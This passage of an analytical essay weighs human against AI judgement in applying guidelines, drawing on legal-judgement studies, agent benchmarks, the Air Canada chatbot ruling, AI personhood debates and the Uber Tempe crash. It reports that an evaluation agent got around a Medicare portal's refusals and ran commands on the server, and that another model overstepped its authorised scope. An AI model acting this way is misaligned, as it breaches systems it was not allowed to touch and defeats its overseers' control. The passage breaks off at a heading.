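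*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case, while the models mostly considered only one of the two. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, a larger effect than Posner and Saran achieved, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

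That pattern suggests that whoever writes the agent's instructions controls how much a guideline yields to the particular case. A hospital that deploys such an agent makes that decision in advance for every patient. The authority that issues the protocol may well prefer this to leaving the decision to each doctor, but then nobody at the bedside is weighing the protocol against the patient's circumstances.

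### Rules, standards and a car accident

If judges depart from the law because they recognize when it should not be applied strictly, their departures should be most sensible where the law gives them discretion. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) tested this with 61 federal judges, who each had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious but realistic car accident case. They had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. A judge sitting in Wyoming had to apply a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. A judge sitting in South Dakota had to apply a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute governs. The accident happened in one of the two states, and the parties shared a home in the other. The experiment also varied which party was sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

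Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no effect of sympathy. In a summary for a law blog, Spamann and Klerman (2023) added that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to decide by the old rule about the place of the accident, and that judges somewhat favoured plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

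These results fit poorly with the view that judges' departures reflect wisdom. Judges given a standard were free to consider the whole situation, but many apparently used a mechanical test that wasn't the law of their state. The sympathy that affected judges in the war crimes case did not appear here, although the sample was again small, with sixty-one judges across eight versions, and the study could have missed a modest effect.

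Posner and Saran later gave the same case to language models. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the governing law with complete consistency and no mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version of the case, under both the rule and the standard.

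Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as a mistake, but they concede that a judge who applies a standard may be using the discretion it grants. A model that makes no mistakes under a standard has matched the researchers' own surface reading of it, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Discretion doesn't excuse the judges' mistakes under the rule, because the place of the accident was in the file.

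The evidence favours the agents on knowing what a guideline requires, at least when the case is short and someone supplies the text and the facts. Judges and doctors do more than this, but it includes something that Van den Bosch and colleagues give as a reason for relying on people.

In the lecture, Posner gave three reasons why he still doesn't expect models to replace judges. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Judges work within a hierarchy of courts that is open to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce. And models learn law from published opinions, which give the official story of how judges decide and not the real one. The third reason is in tension with the first, because if published opinions don't reveal why judges decide as they do, judges' stated reasons have the same defect as a model's. For evenly balanced cases, Posner said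 he would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This is a preference about who should decide when neither answer is better, so tests of competence can't settle it.

### Filling the gaps in a contract

Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska doesn't require much interpretation. A harder test is what a reader does when the text has run out.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real, signed contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, usually a clause about what happens if some event occurs. They then described a situation in which the missing clause would matter and asked people and models to predict what it had said. Because the researchers knew what the parties had written, they had an answer key, which legal interpretation usually lacks.

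Laypeople recovered the hidden term about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers reached 59 percent. The language models were right 88 percent of the time.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals are structured and one-third from the language of the particular contract. Accuracy fell when they withheld the contract, and the predictions changed accordingly when they rewrote a contract to support the opposite answer. The models were nearly perfect when the parties had agreed on something normal for the market. On unusual deals they were right about 60 percent of the time, which was still better than every group of people.

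These numbers make it hard to maintain that AI cannot judge context. A large part of judging context is working out from the rest of a document what its writers probably wanted. An agent that can do this might make a good guess about the volunteer nurse from the protocol's other clauses, for instance if they show that the priority exists to reward risk rather than to get staff back to work.

Every gap in the experiment had an answer that the parties had written, but Hart worried about cases that rule-makers had never decided. Arbel and Hoffman argue that terms the parties might have written but didn't are probably recoverable too, except where the parties deliberately left a disagreement open. This extrapolation is reasonable, but the 88 percent doesn't measure it. The drop to 60 percent also matters, because people who write guidelines sometimes want something unusual, and an agent that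 relies on what guidelines normally say will perform worst in those cases.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object on other grounds, calling interpretation by language models "Potemkin interpretation", a facade with nothing behind it. They argue that people accept a judge's opinion because the judge works forward from the legal materials to a conclusion in a principled way, and that a model does not produce its fluent text that way. Showing that a model is accurate does not answer this objection, which is about what makes a decision legitimate. Arbel and Hoffman reply modestly that courts should treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that either side can contest. They also suggest that the parties to a contract could use a "choice of model" clause to name in advance the model that should fill its gaps. An authority that issues a guideline could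 likewise authorise a particular model to complete it.

### The same question in nine phrasings

A model's accuracy is less useful if its answer depends on how someone asks. In the American case of *Snell*, the court had to consider whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of the word and reported this in a separate opinion, though the answer did not decide the case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that the question assumes that the word has one correct meaning and that a capable model can reliably supply it.

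*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the reliability of models' verdicts by putting 138 short scenarios about insurance claims to 15 models, each in nine phrasings. One phrasing asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed this to "no or yes", asked whether the policyholder was not covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two options in either order. The facts and the policy never changed, so a reliable model should have given the same verdict all nine times.

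This happened in nine of 2,070 possible cases (15 models on 138 scenarios). Three models gave the same verdict on every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question. In two versions of a large Llama model from Meta, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of verdicts in the policyholder's favour by 44 and 46 percentage points.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with about 30 people per scenario. GPT-4 matched people best when given the plain question, but even with a cutoff fitted to the human answers, it predicted the majority's verdict only 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal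 source. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people agreed, perhaps because the others didn't count paint as water.

The headline figure overstates the problem somewhat because it requires the same verdict across all nine phrasings, some of which contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 met that standard on only five of the 138 scenarios, but it gave the same verdict in at least seven phrasings on 125 of them. However, when Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most troublesome phrasings, the verdicts on the other five still agreed in only a third of cases. The models were also old by 2026 standards. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, none of them trained to reason step by step, and took the first word of the answer as the verdict.

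Newer models do better at matching the average human answer. The law professor Jonathan Choi had earlier generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that models' answers were considerably sensitive to wording. *Generative Gap Filling* uses Choi's data in a footnote to assess GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer, while a typical person's was 21 to 23 points away. Asking one of these models is therefore about as good a guide to what people in general think as asking one person.

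If every hospital in a country buys the same agent, however, the agent's odd reading of "on duty" applies to every nurse, whereas the odd readings of several hundred doctors would partly cancel out. The choice of model could then matter more than how anyone phrases a question. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came along and the other side could receive full compensation. When the systems were not told that they were advising as lawyers, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9 percent of the time. Both answers have respectable defenders in legal theory, so a buyer who chooses between the two systems is also choosing between theories of contract, probably without knowing it.

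The evidence is mixed on how well models and people judge whether a guideline fits a case. Models are better than lawyers at identifying what drafters wanted, but they also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the case. People are inconsistent and often wrong, but they weigh the rule against the particular case without being told to. This evidence does not support the unqualified claim that people can judge context and AI cannot.

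### Following company policy over many steps

All of these experiments end when the model gives an answer. An agent has to act on that answer, often over many steps. Companies that want agents to handle refunds or customer records have created demand for tests of whether agents can do so.

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how it works. The agent plays a customer service representative for a shop or an airline. It gets tools to read and change a database, and a written policy on matters such as refunds and change fees. A simulated customer with a history and preferences then makes requests over several turns, and the agent has to help as far as the policy allows.

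Newer benchmarks are stricter about what counts as success. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (October 2026) covers software that companies use to manage their customers. It scores each attempt on its outcome, the agent's steps, whether the agent would be workable in operation, and compliance with policy. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every applicable check. In one example, a user asks for an invalid transfer. The agent refuses without changing any records, and when the user corrects the request, it validates the new one and carries it out. The benchmark would presumably, and rightly, fail an agent that reached the same final state by making the invalid transfer and then undoing it.

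A single success proves little, since most companies will face the same sort of request thousands of times. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent has succeeded in s of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the s successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

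pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts has a pass^1 of 80 percent, a pass^3 of 47 percent (56/120), and a pass^5 of 22 percent (56/252). Sales demonstrations tend to show something like pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k while pass^k falls.

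The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. If two agents each succeed in 80 percent of attempts over a large set of tasks, one might always fail on the same fifth of the tasks and never on the others, so its pass^k is 80 percent for every k. The other might have a one-in-five chance of failing on any task, which makes its pass^8 about 17 percent. A supervisor can find out which tasks the first agent fails on and take them over, but has to check everything the second agent does because it could fail on any task.

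*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) illustrates the effort needed to measure this properly. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. Each model attempts each task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 trials per model.

When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they can still be inconsistent on harder work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform for running a company's internal operations. It used ten different instances of each type of task, whereas τ-bench repeats one instance. This is closer to the position of a triage agent, which must apply the same clause to many different patients.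 An agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a fixed set of tools succeeded in 11.8 percent of instances. It succeeded at least once in ten tries for 42.4 percent of task types, in three out of three for 2 percent, and in ten out of ten for none. This was the weaker kind of agent in the comparison, and the paper argues for agents that work through a command-line terminal instead. The figures also measure task completion rather than obedience to a policy, so many of the failures may have been trouble with the software.

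A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes checking whether the behaviour a benchmark expects complies with the benchmark's own policy. If a policy says that an agent must ask for the reason before cancelling a booking and the answer key omits that step, an agent that follows the policy may lose marks. The check uses a language model to score the match from 1 to 10, so testing whether models can follow policies then depends on a model's judgement of whether a policy fits a case.

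### Staying within an authorised scope

An agent's instructions usually limit where it may act, such as which systems it may access and which records it may change. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

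This is a news report about a company's unpublished tests, and it gives no failure rate to compare with a person's. It is still relevant because a limit such as "Work only on these machines" normally needs little interpretation and has fewer borderline cases than "imminent" or "proportional". A model that oversteps such a limit may have misread it, but it may also have interpreted it correctly and still gone past it in pursuit of the task, in which case more skill at reading guidelines would not help.

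The evidence for agents is weakest when they have to act on a judgement. The evidence for people is not especially strong either. None of these benchmarks reports how often trained staff follow the same policies ten times out of ten, and the judges in the car accident case had the rule in front of them but often didn't apply it. But a person doesn't need to understand the triage protocol better than the agent does to see that the agent is about to change a record it shouldn't change. On the ward, the doctor may help most by watching what the agent does to the queue, and being able to stop it, rather than by second-guessing its reading of "on duty".

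## The Air Canada chatbot: who can answer in law for an agent

The accountability strand holds that people must be responsible because they are legal persons and agents are not. Even an agent that applied every guideline perfectly would have no money to pay damages and no liberty to lose. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, heard a case in which an airline apparently tried to blame its chatbot.

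### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But two words in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the policy did not allow the reduction after the trip.

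Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare in both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November. The following February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, but Moffatt wanted $880.

The bereavement policy was a precise guideline that could be applied without interpreting context. The chatbot still got it wrong, and no employee took part in the conversation.

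Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The airline answered that it could not be liable for information given by its representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for this argument, but the wording is Rivers's reading of the airline's position, and the airline may not have put it that way.

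Rivers rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check them against each other.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $20 higher. He totalled the two ticket prices $10 too low, wrongly correcting Moffatt's accurate sum, and totalled one of the reduced fares $10 too high.

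The decision carries little legal weight. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 (Mondaq, *It was my chatbot not me*) and is not a court (Business Law Today). Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case and provided no information about how the chatbot worked. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) calls the result an incremental development because earlier cases had already dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

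Air Canada's argument would have been a bad one even if the chatbot had been a legal person. Employees are legal persons, and employers generally answer for what they do at work. If a worker in Air Canada's call centre had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline could not have escaped liability by pointing out that the worker was a separate person. Rivers did not need to use this reason, but it would matter in a future case about a modern agent. Such an agent can negotiate with customers and issue refunds, so it is much less like a web page than this chatbot was, but that difference probably wouldn't help the airline.

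### What legal personhood consists of

Besides owing duties and being sued, a legal person can own property, make contracts and sue others. These capacities usually come together, but a legal person can have some without the others. A newborn child can own a house but can't sell it or commit a crime. A company can own the house, sell it and be fined for neglecting it, but it can't vote or go to prison. Lawyers therefore often describe personhood as a bundle of capacities, and a legislature can grant as many or as few of them as it likes.

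Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to act on its behalf. Legislatures could also make agents legal persons, whether or not agents are conscious or intelligent, and the disagreement is about whether they should.

The law treats companies as persons because it is convenient. Otherwise, a supplier selling leather to a business with five hundred owners would have to contract with all of them, perhaps sue them all, and start again whenever one died. A company is a single party to the contract, has its own property, and outlives its members.

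Personhood also determines who bears a loss. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, sold his business in 1892 to a company in which he held all but six of the shares. The company failed, and its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay the creditors. In 1897 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the company was a different person from Salomon, so its debts were not his. The creditors lost their money although everyone knew who had run the business. The law allows such results because limited liability encourages people to invest. Courts set the separation aside only in unusual cases such as fraud.

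A company also needs people to act for it. To decide what a company did or knew, a court looks at what the company's employees did and what its managers knew, and attributes this to the company. This method works badly when an agent acted and no employee knew about it.

### From the company to the person on shift

Rivers held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care. He did not ask who had written, tested or supervised the chatbot. Moffatt got what the accountability strand requires, an explanation of sorts and a sum of money from a legal person, but nobody identified a human being who should have made sure that the chatbot followed the policy.

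A hospital or the company that sold the agent could answer for the triage team in the same way, so the premise that only legal persons can answer doesn't show that the doctor should be the one to do so.

Van den Bosch and colleagues could reply that a hospital can follow a protocol only through its staff. If it pays compensation but gives nobody the job of making sure that placements follow the protocol, it will soon have to pay again. This is a good reason for a liable hospital to give somebody the job, but it doesn't settle who, and the person working with the agent may be a poor choice. Someone at Air Canada who compared the chatbot's answers with the policy page before launch would have prevented the error for every customer. An employee watching conversations as they happened would have caught it for some customers at best.

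Another reply is that certain sanctions work only on human beings. A company can't be jailed or lose a medical licence, and a rich one may treat fines as a business expense. This supports holding individuals to account for serious wrongs, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do for war crimes. But it supports punishing only those who could have prevented the wrong, who may be managers or engineers, rather than whoever was nearest to the system.

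### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to examine several ways of dealing with the harm robots cause, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option, and the one furthest in the future, was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

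The best argument for making an agent a legal person is that it gives the victim someone to sue. Suppose the triage agent places a patient wrongly after the developer has updated it, the hospital has changed its settings and a contractor has supplied faulty data. Each of the three can blame the other two, and the family may never find out whose mistake it was. If the agent were a legal person with its own insured fund, the family could claim against the fund, and the developer, hospital and contractor could argue separately about who should refill it.

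A legislature can get this result more simply, without making the machine a legal person. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) made the best-known case against the idea in *Of, for, and by the People*. They accept that the law could make artificial systems legal persons, but argue that doing so would be morally unnecessary and legally troublesome. One danger is that people would use such persons to shield themselves from liability. A hospital might run its triage through an electronic person with a small fund, and when the fund ran out, it could tell the next family that the agent was to blame. The other danger is that the electronic person itself might violate people's rights and could not be effectively held to account,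 because it had nothing to pay with and nothing else to lose.

This has happened with older artificial persons. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to keep up the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal person and that the states were not liable for its debts, although they had set it up and controlled it. The states later paid the creditors a fraction of the money in a settlement.

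Defenders of electronic persons can answer that Salomon's creditors had the same complaint, and lawmakers kept companies but dealt with such abuses by requiring insurance and accounts and imposing duties on directors. They could do the same here. They could also make an agent's liability additional to its owner's. This last rule would meet the objection, but if the owner remains fully liable, the victim already has someone to sue, and it's hard to see what the electronic person adds apart from its fund, which ordinary insurance could supply.

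The proposal never became law. In 2018 more than 150 European experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it, and in 2019 an expert group advising the Commission on liability found no need for it. The Parliament changed its position in a 2020 resolution, which said AI systems did not need legal personality because somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that causes harm. The EU has instead extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under those rules the manufacturer is liable, and the victim does not have to prove fault.

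### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them full legal persons.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about agents that are too obedient. A manager or an official who wants something illegal done has always needed people to do it, and some of those people refuse, leak or resign. An agent loyal only to its user would do none of these things. They therefore want agents to refuse instructions that would require them to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Earlier scholars assumed that somebody would have to translate statutes into code for this. O'Keefe and colleagues think that current models can read the statutes themselves, and the contract and appeal experiments described earlier give that view some support.

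Nobody can fine or imprison an agent, so a legal duty placed on one would work mostly in advance. Developers would train agents to treat the law as binding on them, and a government could refuse to use any agent that had not been shown to do so. An agent that broke its duty would not be punished, but its developer might lose a customer.

The law may not need to give agents duties of their own. Developers could train an agent to refuse whatever would be illegal for a human in its place, and governments could require that training. But the law doesn't always specify what a human in the agent's place would have to do, since no human works as thousands of simultaneous copies. Giving agents legal duties would help here, because legislatures and courts could then work out what those duties were, though a regulator could also clarify matters by issuing a standard for developers.

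Under the proposal, agents would have duties but still couldn't answer for breaking them, so a person would have to. The accountability strand doesn't distinguish between having a duty and answering for it. The proposal is a bigger problem for the competence strand. If the protocol had legal force and a doctor told a law-following agent to move a friend up the queue, the agent would refuse. The agent would then be making sure the team followed the guideline, by restraining the doctor.

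Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would instead start with rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. The systems would then have something to gain from cooperating with people and something to lose by attacking them. If this worked, agents could bear consequences, and premise 7 would be much weaker. But the proposal requires systems that care about what they own, and letting them accumulate property could make the liability shields that worried Bryson and colleagues considerably larger.

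### States that rule personhood out

Some American states, by contrast, have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho banned granting personhood to artificial intelligence in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise AI personhood. All three laws also list animals and parts of the natural environment, so the legislators were evidently also thinking of cases like the Whanganui River.

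The case for banning electronic personhood is that refusing it now is easier than withdrawing it later, when electronic persons might own property and employ lawyers. A ban also stops a court from creating such persons by accident while trying to do justice in a single case.

But a ban doesn't settle who will pay a victim. A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses this more directly, without mentioning personhood. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the system caused it autonomously. This rules out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it.

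People may also be able to get round bans on AI personhood. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already allows something close to an AI person. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then leave the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt this would work, because many states dissolve a company that stays without members for long. If it did work, the legal person would be the company rather than the program, so the ban might not apply.

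### The Medicare portal

All of these proposals deal with hypothetical cases in which an agent does harm that no person ordered. A real case occurred in June 2026, though the harm was small. OpenAI had given an agent questions about public medical spending in Australia as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages later tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

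The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the refusals. OpenAI's security team later said that the agent had got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

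OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and nobody there dealt with the email until the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks after the email was sent. He also promised to find out why the government's own systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

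In October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and admitted that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

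So a senior executive flew in to answer for the company. Most of what he conceded was about the three months after the break-in, when people at OpenAI had made decisions he could explain and regret. OpenAI maintained that its models had taken actions it "did not intend" in the break-in itself. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why an agent without the usual safeguards had open access to the internet. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, asked this in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), and wanted the company prosecuted and its officers held accountable.

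A prosecution would have been difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in the same article, gave the example of the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. The agent isn't a legal person, so it can't have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the intent or knowledge, which is very hard when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Australian federal law lets a prosecutor attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated or encouraged the offence, but that law was written for companies whose employees commit the act.

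Nobody has tested this in court. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's story, reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law, but that is a journalist's summary, and no court or prosecutor has ruled on it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalty.

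The Australian government has mainly responded by planning new legislation. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach, but it did not publish the review. It intends to set up an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to require companies to report such incidents. Reporting has been voluntary until now, as OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report. A bill is due in 2027.

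The recommendation that bears most directly on legal personhood is a "failure to prevent" offence, which is still only an option for officials to consider. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, because the offence would be the failure to take reasonable precautions. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the purpose was to stop anyone from arguing that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

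Such an offence would fill the gap that Hattie describes without making the agent a person. It would not satisfy Walsh, who told the Guardian that AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Legislators could meet part of his objection by setting fines as a share of turnover, as EU data protection law does. They would also have to decide whom the offence should cover. The recommendation applies it to the company that developed the model, so if a triage agent went wrong on the ward, the offence would cover its developer but not the hospital that bought it or the doctor who worked with it.

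## The Uber crash in Tempe: a person held responsible with little control

A self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to supervise the car, whereas nobody was supervising Air Canada's chatbot when it misled a customer. Vasquez is the only person convicted over the death.

The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system, an agent that steered, braked and changed lanes by itself on routes Uber had mapped beforehand. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera pointed at Vasquez. The timeline below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision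 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | None |
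| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | System recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounds, system plans to slow gradually |
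| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but it could not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal assigned to that type of object, such as following a lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its past positions. Herzberg's classification kept changing, so the system kept discarding the positions that showed her walking steadily across the road. It might have predicted a crossing for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one, and its design did not account for jaywalking.

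When the system did recognise the emergency, Uber's design stopped it from braking hard. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system waited one second, without alerting the driver, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It could then use only about three-quarters of the braking available on that road, and only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

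The Volvo came with its own emergency braking for pedestrians. Uber set this to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

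### What the driver had to do

Vasquez had to follow several guidelines. Arizona law requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian" and forbids them to watch television or other images on a display while driving. Uber required her to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. It also banned phones.

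"Due care" is a standard, and the word "driving" has some open texture when a machine controls the car. A lawyer could argue about whether someone who supervises a car is driving it. Uber's phone ban was not open to that kind of argument, and applying it took no skill at reading context.

Records from Vasquez's phone show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Tempe police identified it as *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her lawyers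 later said that she had only been listening to the show.

Uber had also chosen how its cars were supervised. When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to log events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Logging was simpler on a tablet, but the person who was supposed to watch the road now had to look away from it to log events.

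Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Uber usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number may have been much higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager.

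### Who answered for the death

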